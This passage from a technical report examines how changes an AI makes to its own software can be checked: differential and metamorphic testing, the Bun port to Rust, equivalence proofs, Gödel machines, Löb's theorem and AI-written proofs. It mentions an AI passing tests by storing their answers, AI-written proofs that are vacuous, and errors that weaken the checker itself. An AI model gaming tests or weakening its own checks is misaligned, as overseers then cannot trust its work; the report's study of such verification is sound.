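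This suggests that accumulated damage lowers the repair rate, though the comparison is imperfect. Each stage used only programs the model had already failed on, so the last stage contained especially difficult cases. The models also ran with little or no extended reasoning. Jaiswal and colleagues call the damage "irrecoverable", meaning that the same model could not repair it in five rounds. A team that had kept the original file could restore it at once.

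An AI that maintains its own software can also be misled by error reports, code comments and evaluation results that an earlier mistake has corrupted. Errors would compound most if one of them weakened the checker. In the repair and damage model, the long-run correct share falls from 95% to 68% when the checker catches 90% of damaging edits instead of 99%. If some of the extra errors weaken the checker further, the share keeps falling. This is the only way errors could reach a critical mass without first causing visible failures. None of these experiments tested it, because the researchers kept their tests out of the models' reach.

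### Following errors across generations

None of these experiments followed individual errors through successive generations of a system that modifies itself. Orlanski and colleagues' agents extended their own earlier code, but this was ordinary application code, and the agents themselves stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* comes closer because its agents rewrote their own tools, but the main account reports the agents' scores, not the history of particular errors. Roy's Kitchen Loop maintained some of its own scripts, but Roy did not count the errors that its tests missed.

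To measure how undetected errors build up, researchers would have to keep every version and write a separate set of tests hidden from the system. Running all the versions on each failing input would show when each error appeared and whether a later change removed it, which is enough to estimate *u* and *r* for the errors the hidden tests can find. The experiment would take fairly little compute for changes to a harness or to serving code, but changes to training code would require training a new model in every generation.

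## Checking the new version against the old one

An AI that only has to make a program faster needs no written specification, because the old version already gives a result for every input. If *P* is the old version and *P*′ the new one, verification must check that *P*′(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every permitted input *x*.

Comparing the new version with the old one catches errors the AI introduced while optimising, but not errors the new version inherited from the old. For example, running both versions of the scoring program on the list 100, 104 reveals the early exit. The comparison misses the wrong starting value because both versions return 0 for the list −4, −2.

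A strict comparison with the old version can reject a correct fix. If the old code wrongly returns 0 when the highest score is −2, the comparison will reject a rewrite to `max(scores)`, which returns −2, and accept `max([0] + scores)`, which still returns 0. Someone therefore has to look at each difference and decide which version is right.

Many changes should alter some of a program's behaviour, and the old version can't be used to check that part. Suppose the team asks the AI to repair the starting value. The old and new versions should still agree on every list with at least one score of zero or above, and a comparison can test that. But the old results are wrong for lists with only negative scores, so comparing against them wouldn't distinguish a correct new version from one that returned −1 for every such list. The team needs a specification to check the results for those lists.

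Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, divided the tests in this way when they trained a model to repair contest programs. Each repair started from a program that failed a known test. They rewarded the model only if the new program passed that test and every test the old one had passed.

### Running both versions

A regression test stores an input with the result the old version gave or should have given, and the team runs it again on each new version. This takes little effort, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to store. If the team simply recorded the old version's results, the tests also require new versions to reproduce the old one's errors. For example, if the stored result for −4, −2 is 0, a version with the starting value corrected would fail the test.

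*Differential testing* needs no stored results. It generates inputs, runs both versions on each and reports any difference:

```
for _ in range(n):
    scores = random_list()
    if best_old(scores) != best_new(scores):
        report(scores)
```

The old version supplies the expected result, so *n* can be in the millions. The errors the test finds depend mostly on `random_list`. Suppose it produces two whole-number scores between 0 and 104. The early exit goes wrong when the first score is at least 100 and the second is higher, which is true of 10 of the 11,025 possible lists, or about 1 in 1,100. If the generator stops at 100, no list triggers the error, so the test can't find it however many times it runs.

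If the software remembers earlier inputs, the test has to compare the old and new versions on whole sequences of inputs. Testing one input at a time would miss a fault like the one in Anthropic's caching change, which appears only from the second request after a pause.

### How many random tests are enough

Let *p* be the share of generated inputs that trigger a fault. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

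(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

With the two-score lists above, 1,000 tests miss the early exit about 40% of the time, and 5,000 tests miss it about 1% of the time. If one input in a million triggers a fault, a million tests have about a 37% chance of missing it, and reducing that to 5% takes three million. A service that handles a billion requests a day would trigger it about a thousand times daily.

Nobody knows *p* in advance, and it can be very small. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram looked for faults in tiny abstract machines that appear to add 1 to a number. One of them works for every input from 0 to 14 but turns 15 into 20, and it fails again on every sixteenth number after that. Testing inputs in order from 0 would give fifteen passes before the first failure, whereas 50 inputs drawn at random would have a 96% chance of exposing the fault. Random sampling does worse on another of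 his programs, which behaves in a few familiar ways until input 97,439 produces something quite different. He argues that faults can be arbitrarily rare, so no fixed number of tests is enough for all programs.

Wolfram found his machines by listing all the possible ones rather than writing them for a purpose, so they are poor evidence of how often rare faults occur in ordinary software. They may be better evidence for code from an AI system that generates thousands of variants and keeps the ones that pass the tests.

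Raising *p* often helps more than raising *n*. The lines that add the early exit contain the number 100, so scores on either side of it are worth trying. If the generator draws only from 99, 100 and 101, one in nine two-score lists triggers the error, and the chance that 40 tests all miss it is less than 1%.

Tang and colleagues trained their model to look for inputs in this way. In a second role, as the Auditor, the model reads a repaired program and writes a test aimed at the remaining faults. In one example, a program calculates how far lanterns must shine to light a whole street, but the faulty version never checks the stretch before the first lantern. A tester who notices the missing check would put every lantern at the far end, which a tester who has not seen the code is unlikely to try. The Auditor also had to work out the correct answer to its own test, and sometimes got it wrong.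 This step is unnecessary when an optimisation is meant to preserve behaviour, because the old version supplies the answer.

### Rounding and tolerances

Exact equality is too strict for much AI software, because it consists largely of arithmetic on rounded numbers. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A fast processor routine adds many numbers in parallel, and therefore in a different order from the old one, so its results differ slightly even when it is correct. Testers accept such differences up to a tolerance ε, for example whenever

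|*P*′(*x*) − *P*(*x*)| ≤ ε·|*P*(*x*)|.

A real fault can change a result by less than the tolerance. Suppose a routine averages 10,004 similar scores in blocks of eight and skips the last four, but still divides by 10,004. The result is about 0.04% too low, so it passes a check with a tolerance of 0.1%. Short lists expose the fault, because it makes the average of 20 similar scores about 20% too low. The direction of the differences is also a clue, since rounding usually pushes some results up and others down, but this fault lowers every average of positive scores.

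A numerical difference that looks harmless can also affect the code that uses the number. If two models score 71.04 and 71.05, a tolerance of 0.1% is about seven times the gap between them, so a new scoring routine could stay within the tolerance and still reverse their ranking.

Small differences can also accumulate when each version is checked only against the one before it. If each check allows a difference of 0.1%, the output after 100 successive versions can differ from the original by about 10%. Comparing every version with one fixed reference version prevents this drift.

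Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* that any standard looser than equality is only a partial specification, so a rewrite can meet it and still drop behaviour that other code relies on. They recommend deriving the tolerance from what that code can observe. They also cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU routines that one optimisation harness had accepted.

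### Relations between results

*Metamorphic testing* checks whether a program's results on related inputs have the expected relationship to each other. The tester needs to know that relationship, but not the correct result for each input.

Shuffling a list, for instance, should not change its highest score. The version with the early exit returns 100 for [100, 104] but 104 for [104, 100], which reveals the error without using the old version. Adding 5 to every score should also raise the result by 5. The original program returns 0 for [−4, −2], so by this rule it should return 5 for [1, 3], but it returns 3. This check exposes the inherited error, which comparing the two versions could not do.

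The method is most useful when a change should alter the results. A new model should give different answers from the old one, but apart from rounding and deliberate randomness, its answer to one user still shouldn't depend on which other requests the serving code processed in the same batch. Passing such tests proves little on its own, because a program that returned the lowest score would satisfy both relations above.

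### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it chooses which versions to keep. People supply a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. The system compiles the new versions, runs the evaluator on them, and returns only the correct, top-ranked ones to the pool it takes its next starting points from.

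When Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025, it described three changes to the company's own software and chips, each with a different safeguard. One sped up a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The AI could change only how the routine divided the matrices into blocks, not the multiplication itself. The routine ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

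Another change rewrote low-level code for attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. The AI had much more freedom here. The developers compared its versions with the unmodified code on random inputs throughout the search, and experts then checked that the final version was correct for all inputs. In the third case, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future chip, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked.

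Limiting what the AI can edit takes little effort and works for any number of changes, but it rules out most optimisations. The other two changes relied on specialists at the end, and enough specialists would be hard to find for thousands of changes.

Researchers can sometimes check a program's answer without checking the program itself, but only if the answer is easier to check than to find. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for an upper bound on ω, a number that describes how the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. The researchers rounded the program's solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything from those, replacing each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction. They could not test the new program by whether its answer matched the old one's,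 because the aim was a better bound. An error in the rewritten program could make them miss a good bound but could not give them a false one, provided the recalculation was correct.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Claude Code runs on it, so it is part of Claude's harness, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the translation took 11 days and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic and used an early version of its Fable 5 model.

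He wanted Rust's protection against memory errors but otherwise as few changes in behaviour as possible, so the Zig version was the reference. About 64 instances of Claude worked at once. For each file, one wrote the Rust version, two looked for departures from the Zig code, and another applied the corrections.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged on both versions. Two days after the first run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Claude kept fixing the code until the whole suite passed on all six platforms. On Debian Linux, the suite comprised 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

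He merged the port on 14 May. By 8 July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One error involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. In Zig, `assert(f())` always runs `f`. The Rust counterpart, `debug_assert!(f())`, runs it only in debug builds, the versions that developers use for testing. In release builds, the compiler leaves out the line. Claude's translation put a call with a side effect inside such an assertion, so automatic page reloading worked for developers but broke for some users. Comparing debug builds could not have found this error.

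Another regression appeared when Bun read text that began with a particular two-byte mark and had an odd number of bytes after it. The Zig version ignored the last byte, and the Rust version crashed. About 1 in 131,000 files of random bytes would trigger the crash, so a run of 100,000 random tests would miss it nearly half the time.

A third regression combined an error Claude introduced with one it inherited, and users needed both fixed. Bun keeps long file names in a list that grows in blocks. Claude left a placeholder of 64 for the block size, which had been 2,048, and this cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects have more files than that. When the list filled up, the program also reached an off-by-one error that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

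These regressions are the best-documented self-introduced errors so far. Unlike the nine earlier cases, they seem to meet all three conditions, since Claude did the translation, Bun was already part of its harness, and the Zig version did not have the errors. However, Sumner says he used Claude for "much of" the rewrite, so a person may have written some of the faulty lines. Also, the rewrite's main purpose was stability, not speed, although the new version is 2–5% faster.

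Claude Code has run on the Rust version since a release on 17 June. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy. According to Sumner, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and otherwise "barely anyone noticed". He doesn't say whether any of the 19 regressions affected it.

Some differences from the Zig version were improvements. Sumner counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. Prisma, a company that hosts other people's programs, had struggled with memory leaks and with database connections that did not recover after a pause. Both problems were gone when it tried the Rust version. One of Bun's own tests failed because it required a parser to give up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust parser used less memory and could read the file.

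The public release, version 1.4.0, followed in August. Bun's announcement lists many new features alongside the port, which makes later faults hard to attribute. Two weeks later, jarred's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) labelled at least 13 of the problems fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could stop too early. The release notes don't separate the port's errors from those of the new features, but a programmer could do so by running each failing input on the last Zig version, the first Rust version and 1.4.0. The team released another update the next day, and dylan's *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) traces at least one of the regressions fixed in that update to 1.4.1.

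### Proving two versions equal

A proof of equality covers every input, including those nobody would think to test. For a list of two scores, *a* and *b*, the original program returns max(0, *a*, *b*). The version with the early exit returns *a* if *a* is at least 100, and max(0, *a*, *b*) otherwise. The results differ only if *a* ≥ 100 and *b* > *a*. A *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, would find an example such as *a* = 100 and *b* = 101. If the specification caps scores at 100, no such values exist, and the solver can prove that the versions agree on every list of two scores.

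Compiler developers call this approach *translation validation*. Proving that a compiler will translate every program correctly is a huge task, so in 1998 Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed proving each translation correct separately, by comparing the compiler's output with its input. The proof does not depend on how the compiler works, so the same approach suits an AI, whose workings nobody could prove correct.

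Alive2, a tool from 2021, does this for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. It follows loops only for a limited number of rounds. With a limit of one round, such a tool would accept the early exit in the scoring program, because the error appears only with two or more scores. It can also fail to confirm a correct rewrite. Ye and colleagues note that Alive2 accepts only 38.2% of the test programs from LLM-Vectorizer, which uses a language model to rewrite loops. Another system, which combines a similar limited check with a language model as judge, has a reported false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

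No tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Suppose one program returns 0 immediately, and another runs some program *Q* first and then returns 0. The two are equivalent exactly when *Q* eventually stops. A tool that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Wolfram considers a complete proof of correctness essentially impossible for a program that does anything computationally significant, because a program whose behaviour people can fully foresee hardly needs running. His argument is weaker when comparing two versions of a program. If both go through the same steps, a proof can match them step by step without predicting their outcome.

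Ye and colleagues found that AI agents can often produce such proofs. They gave 189 small functions to an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol to speed up. The functions were in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving statements about them. A rewrite counted only if Lean accepted a proof that it gave the same output as the original on every permitted input. The agent managed this for 156 functions. The median gain across all 189 was 12%, but a few functions ran thousands of times faster.

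One of the rewrites adds an early exit, much like the one in the scoring program. The original function counts how often each item occurs in a list and then looks for one that makes up more than half of it. The new version stops as soon as any count passes half. This is safe because two different items can't each make up more than half of a list, which the agent proved. An attempt to prove that the scoring program's early exit is safe would fail at this step.

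Ye and colleagues also suggest a way to use a rewrite that is correct only under some condition. The program first tests the condition, then runs the new version if it holds and the old version if it does not. This would not help the scoring program, because checking that no score exceeds 100 means reading the whole list, which the early exit was meant to avoid.

These proofs take the old program as the standard, so a new program that is proved equivalent keeps the old one's errors. For example, an agent could prove that `max([0] + scores)` returns the same result as the original scoring program on every list. If the program is meant to return the highest score, both versions are wrong when every score is negative, because they return 0.

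Real applications are rarely written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had agents translate 40 existing programs into it, testing each translation against the original. The translations passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, compared with 68.2% when a single agent translated the same programs directly. The single agent failed completely on nine programs, and on others it reproduced the common behaviour but missed details such as rare combinations of options, malformed inputs and exact error messages. Agents then made 92 rewrites, with proofs, to 17 of the translated programs. These proofs connect the faster Lean code to the slower Lean code, but only tests connect the Lean code to the original program.

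The optimised Lean programs were also about seven times slower than the originals on average, so they aren't yet practical replacements. The agents rewrote only functions that always finish and don't read files or use the network. Much of an AI's serving code and harness does little besides read files and use the network.

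## Proving the changed program correct

A proof that two versions agree cannot expose an error they share. A proof against a written specification can, because the old program is no longer the standard. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification for the scoring program might look like this:

```
method Best(scores: seq<int>) returns (top: int)
  requires |scores| > 0
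  ensures top in scores
  ensures forall s :: s in scores ==> s <= top
```

The `requires` line is a condition that callers must meet, in this case that the list has at least one score. The `ensures` lines are conditions that the result must then meet. It must be one of the scores, and no score can be higher. Dafny translates the code and these lines into logical formulas, and a solver tries to prove them for every permitted list.

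The inherited starting value of 0 violates the first `ensures` line, because the program returns 0 for the list −4, −2, which does not contain 0. The early exit that the AI added violates the second, because the program returns a value lower than 104 for the list 100, 104. The proof fails in both cases, and checking it doesn't require an older version of the program or a record of who wrote each part.

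The proof covers only what the specification states. If the specification left out the line `top in scores`, a program with the wrong starting value would still pass verification, and so would one that adds 1 to the highest score.

A failed proof is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the solver may be unable to verify a correct program without a hint, such as the statement that `top` is always the highest score read so far. Somebody has to write these hints, so *AlgoVeri* (2026), a set of tasks for testing AI-written proofs, treats a verified program as code, specification and proof together.

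### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program acts in the world, using whatever method its designers chose. Another part searches for a rewrite and a proof that making it is better than leaving the program unchanged.

"Better" refers to a utility function *u*, for example the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life. The proof has to end in a statement of the form

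*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*).

The right-hand side includes everything the unchanged machine might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. The machine therefore skips a small improvement if waiting is worth more. It doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. To justify making a subroutine twice as fast, it may be enough to prove that the time saved exceeds the time needed to make the change.

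To prove such a statement, the machine needs axioms that describe

- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware
- which events bring rewards and which actions have costs
- how the environment may respond to the machine's actions
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability
- the machine's complete initial state, including its program
- the utility function.

If the axioms are true, the machine can't make a rewrite that lowers its expected utility, so it can't introduce errors that matter for that utility. It may also repair errors already in its program, since the axioms describe that program, including its faults. But it has no such protection against errors in the axioms. If a hardware axiom omits how a chip rounds numbers, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

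Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Writing true axioms for a modern processor would be a very large task, and for an environment that includes the internet it may be impossible. The search for proofs is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs small proof-generating programs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks with its length. With 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs one second to produce its proof, the search could take about 3 trillion years. Schmidhuber calls the searcher's order of complexity optimal, but that measure ignores constant factors, including the 10²⁰ here. The machine could in principle speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the change is useful.

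Some useful rewrites also can't be proved useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore a rewrite whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much in such cases either. That seems too dismissive, because engineers routinely adopt useful changes based on tests, without proof. Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests rather than proof.

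### Proofs from an untrusted author

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so George Necula's *proof-carrying code* (1997) leaves finding it to the program's author. Suppose a computer's owner has published a safety policy, for instance that programs may only read memory assigned to them. A stranger who sends the computer a program includes a proof that the program follows the policy. The computer works out from the program which formula needs proving, then checks the proof line by line.

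If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program still obeys the policy. The owner therefore needs to trust only the policy and the small program that checks the proof, not the author or the tool that found the proof. Necula and Peter Lee tried this on packet filters, short programs that an operating system runs to select network traffic. After one check on arrival, the filters could run at full speed with no further safety checks.

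The same arrangement suits an AI that edits its own software. The AI submits a proof with each change, and a fixed checker accepts the change only if the proof is valid. A valid proof establishes the property it covers, regardless of the AI's skill or aims. An AI that stores the answers to three tests can pass those tests, but it can't prove that its program returns the highest score in every list.

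The checker should be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a paper on an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, gives this as one reason for choosing that language. Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small program, has checked every step, however strange the AI's attempt was. Dafny relies on a far more complex solver, and an error in that solver could lead Dafny to accept a false claim.

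*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the idea to systems that can change their own rules. Its example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that lets users redefine parts of the language. In this language `(+ 1 2)` gives 3, and a user proposes that a number in first position should multiply the rest, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The checker accepts the change because it comes with a Lean proof that every expression that already had a result keeps it. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

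### Löb's theorem

The rules for accepting changes in Amin's interpreter can themselves be changed, through another checker one level up. An AI that improves its own software may likewise want to replace its proof checker. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) point out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that a powerful proof system can't, in the obvious way, establish the reliability of another system like itself without becoming inconsistent, a difficulty that ordinary software doesn't have.

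The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a proof system strong enough for arithmetic, let *T* ⊢ φ mean that *T* proves the statement φ, and let □φ stand for the statement "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If *T* ⊢ (□φ → φ), then *T* ⊢ φ.

If a proof system *T* can prove that φ is true whenever φ has a proof in *T*, then *T* can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a limit on how far a proof system can trust itself.

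The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and add to *T* the assumption that φ is false. The extended system then proves that *T* does not prove φ. But *T* fails to prove φ exactly when adding "φ is false" causes no contradiction, so the extended system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. The assumption that φ is false therefore contradicts *T*, so *T* proves φ.

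Now suppose an AI carries out an action *a* only if *T* proves good(*a*), the statement that *a* is good. It considers replacing itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule. Before doing so, it wants to prove in *T* that everything the successor does will be good. The natural argument is that the successor will act only on what *T* proves, and that whatever *T* proves is true. The second half of this argument requires

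□good(*a*) → good(*a*)

for every action *a*. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that every action is good, including deleting all the company's data. If *T* is reliable, the AI therefore can't complete the argument, and it has to reject a successor that works exactly as it does.

An AI cannot check a more intelligent successor by examining its actions one by one. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an AI able to predict all of the successor's actions in detail would already be as intelligent as the successor. The AI therefore needs a general argument about the successor's actions.

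Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this problem the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" in their sense if it approves successors much like itself, which approve similar successors in turn. One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later system add the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An AI that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, and so on, but after three replacements the AI uses *T*₀ and can't approve another successor of this kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but thought these only partly solved the underlying problem.

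Making it too easy for an agent to trust its successors causes a different failure. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives an example called the procrastination paradox. An agent must press a button, but can do it on any day. Today it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to that version. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button. According to a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both authors worked, simple approaches in the paper's model either allow this failure or prevent the agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites.

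Researchers disagree about how far the obstacle extends beyond logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that it affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in economics and computer science, and offers two replacements that avoid it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch conditions under which such agents would preserve their properties. *Vingean Reflection* itself considers it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Today's coding agents certainly don't, so Löb's theorem does not stop them from rewriting anything, though it does limit what a proof can establish about the rewrite.

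### When the checker stays fixed and when it changes

The obstacle does not arise if people choose a property and a proof checker and keep both where the AI can't change them. The AI can then rewrite its serving code a thousand times, with a new proof each time, and the thousandth version has the property as surely as the first. Errors that violate the property can't build up, because the checker rejects each one when it first appears. The proof system *T* only has to prove things about serving code. People trust *T* itself because mathematicians have used and studied it for decades.

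Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests a similar approach for self-modifying machines, which is to restrict the parts of their source code that they may rewrite. This restriction is motivated by logic, but it resembles the protected verification layer that Lenat gave Eurisko for practical reasons.

Even replacing the checker causes no problem if the new one only applies the old rules faster. The AI has to prove that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject. This is an ordinary statement about two programs, and *T* can prove it without proving that its own rules are reliable.

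The trouble starts when the AI changes the rules. Suppose a proof of φ would be a million lines long, but the AI has a short proof that this long proof exists. To save time, it adds a rule that lets the checker accept φ on the strength of the short one. If *T* is reliable, the new rule is harmless. But to certify the rule, *T* would have to prove that whenever the short proof exists, the long one does too:

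□□φ → □φ.

This has the same form as the premise of Löb's theorem, with □φ in place of φ. *T* can therefore prove it only for statements φ for which it already has the short proof, and can't certify the rule in general. People could still add the rule because they trust *T*, but the old checker would not have verified it. A Gödel machine can run into the same difficulty, since it can rewrite its own proof searcher.

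### Verified compilers

Compilers are the most relevant practical successes, because a compiler rewrites every program it receives and is supposed to preserve the program's behaviour. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a compiler for the language C, and used the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) to prove that the translated program does only what the original allows. This proof covers all future translations, whereas translation validation checks each one separately.

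In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of testing C compilers with millions of random programs. They found errors in the middle stages, where most of the optimisation takes place, of every compiler except CompCert, which they had tested for about six years of processor time. They did find errors in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. For example, it sometimes produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the chip left out that limit.

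CakeML is a verified compiler for a version of the language ML. Ramana Kumar and colleagues first proved the compiler correct in the proof assistant HOL4. They then ran it on its own source code inside HOL4. This produced the compiler in machine code and a theorem that this machine code is correct, so they did not have to rely on an unverified compiler to translate the verified one.

CakeML does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because HOL4 stayed fixed and outside the compiler. Kumar's 2016 Cambridge dissertation came closer to the theorem's limit. He used the same methods to build a verified checker for higher-order logic, the logic that HOL4 uses. To prove that this logic is reliable, he had to assume the existence of a mathematical universe larger than any the logic can prove to exist. The same kind of extra assumption separates *T*₁ from *T*₀.

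Specialists spent years on these proofs, as they did on the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel that Russell and colleagues cite as evidence of progress in verification. An AI that changes its software many times a day would need each proof within minutes.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models can now write some of these proofs. The first widely used test, DafnyBench, consists of 782 Dafny programs with their specifications, and the model only has to fill in the hints the solver needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the best result when DafnyBench was released was 68%, from Claude 3 Opus. A later system, DafnyPro, reached about 86%, judging by the figures in *AxDafny* (2026).

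Harder tasks bring lower scores. Results for Lean and for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, are also available:

| Task | AI system | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 77 classical algorithms, Dafny | Gemini-3-Flash | 40.3% |
| The same algorithms, Verus | Gemini-3-Flash | 24.7% |
| The same algorithms, Lean | Gemini-3-Flash | 7.8% |
| The same algorithms, Lean | *Goedel-Code-Prover* | 62.3% |
| Functions in large Rust projects, Verus | KVerus | 51.0% |
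| Programming-contest problems, verified Rust code from a description | VCG | 7.8% |

The first four rows, from *Goedel-Code-Prover*, show that a specialised system can prove far more in Lean than a general model, even though Lean was the general model's weakest language. *WybeCoder* (2026) found that as agents made more attempts, the share of problems on which their code passed the tests soon approached 100%, while the share with a successful proof rose much more slowly. For now, a company that required a proof for every change would therefore reject many correct changes.

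*KVerus* (2026) is the closest of these to everyday engineering. Besides the benchmark result, its system verified 23 previously unproven functions in CortenMM, the memory-management code of the Asterinas operating system. It wrote 1,387 lines of proof, or 21% of the project's total. The paper still recommends that people review the proofs, which maintainers have to understand when the code changes.

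*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust high success rates. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short tasks, using the instructions from an earlier study. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line to state what the result should be, so Dafny had proved things such as that the program stops, but nothing about whether its answer was right. Only 1.9% had an `ensures` line that referred to the separately written specification, though a line that doesn't refer to it can still be meaningful.

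Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, rejects proofs that do not refer to the specification. Of the programs that passed this stricter check, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. The most likely cause is that the AI wrote specifications that were too weak, although the tests alone don't establish this. One of the paper's examples is nearly the same as the earlier scoring program. The task is to return the highest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 can have a valid proof.

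### What proofs leave out

Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification result: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Either the assumptions or the requirements can be wrong. Their example of a wrong requirement is that a robot vacuum cleaner should pick up as much dirt as possible, which it can satisfy by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. They add that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code, and that nobody can prove a specification right because what people want has no formal definition to check it against.

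The assumptions φ cover everything around the verified code. In the case of Claude's wrong tokens, a proof about Anthropic's source code would have assumed that the XLA compiler translated the code correctly, which it did not. A verified compiler would remove that assumption but leave others about the chip, the operating system and data from outside. Dafny can ensure that no verified caller passes a score of 104 to a function whose `requires` line forbids it, but a file that the program reads could still contain 104, so the program has to check such inputs as it runs.

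Learned weights are a bigger gap in what can be proved. Researchers can prove that training code calculates each step as intended, but this proof establishes little about how the trained model will behave. They can sometimes prove a narrow property of a small network, such as a limit on how much an output can change when an input changes slightly. But nobody has a specification of "gives correct and helpful answers" to prove against, so companies rely on statistical tests to decide whether to accept a new model.

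Proving the program correct again after each change also takes work. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often an existing proof still works after a change that leaves a program's results the same. They made 458 variants of 185 small Lean programs, separately proved each variant equivalent to its original, and then checked the original correctness proofs, unaltered, against the new code.

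Storing a function's result in a named variable before returning it broke none of the proofs, but moving code into a helper function broke most of them. After such a move, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked on average, and between 13% and 27% of those by three specialised AI provers. The human proofs broke because nearly all of them start by replacing the function's name with its definition. After the move, that definition is just a call to the helper, and the remaining proof steps don't work on it.

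Many of the repairs were equally simple. Where Mandiga and Li could try changing a single name in the proof, the change repaired 51 of 54 failures of human-written proofs and 58 of 85 failures of AI-written ones. But the programs with human proofs had a median length of one line, and the changes to the programs only rearranged code. An optimisation that replaces the algorithm usually needs a new argument that the result is still right. The AI provers in the study were not good at writing proofs from scratch, and with five attempts per task they proved between 14% and 16% of the original programs correct.

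## Statistical tests for accepting a change

When a proof is not possible, as with a newly trained model or new instructions in a harness, developers have to measure whether the new version is better than the old one. They give both versions the same tasks and use the scores to decide which version to keep. The score depends on correct answers, not on agreement with the old version, so a change that fixes an inherited error can raise it. The comparison still misses errors that both versions share.

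### Selection on noisy scores

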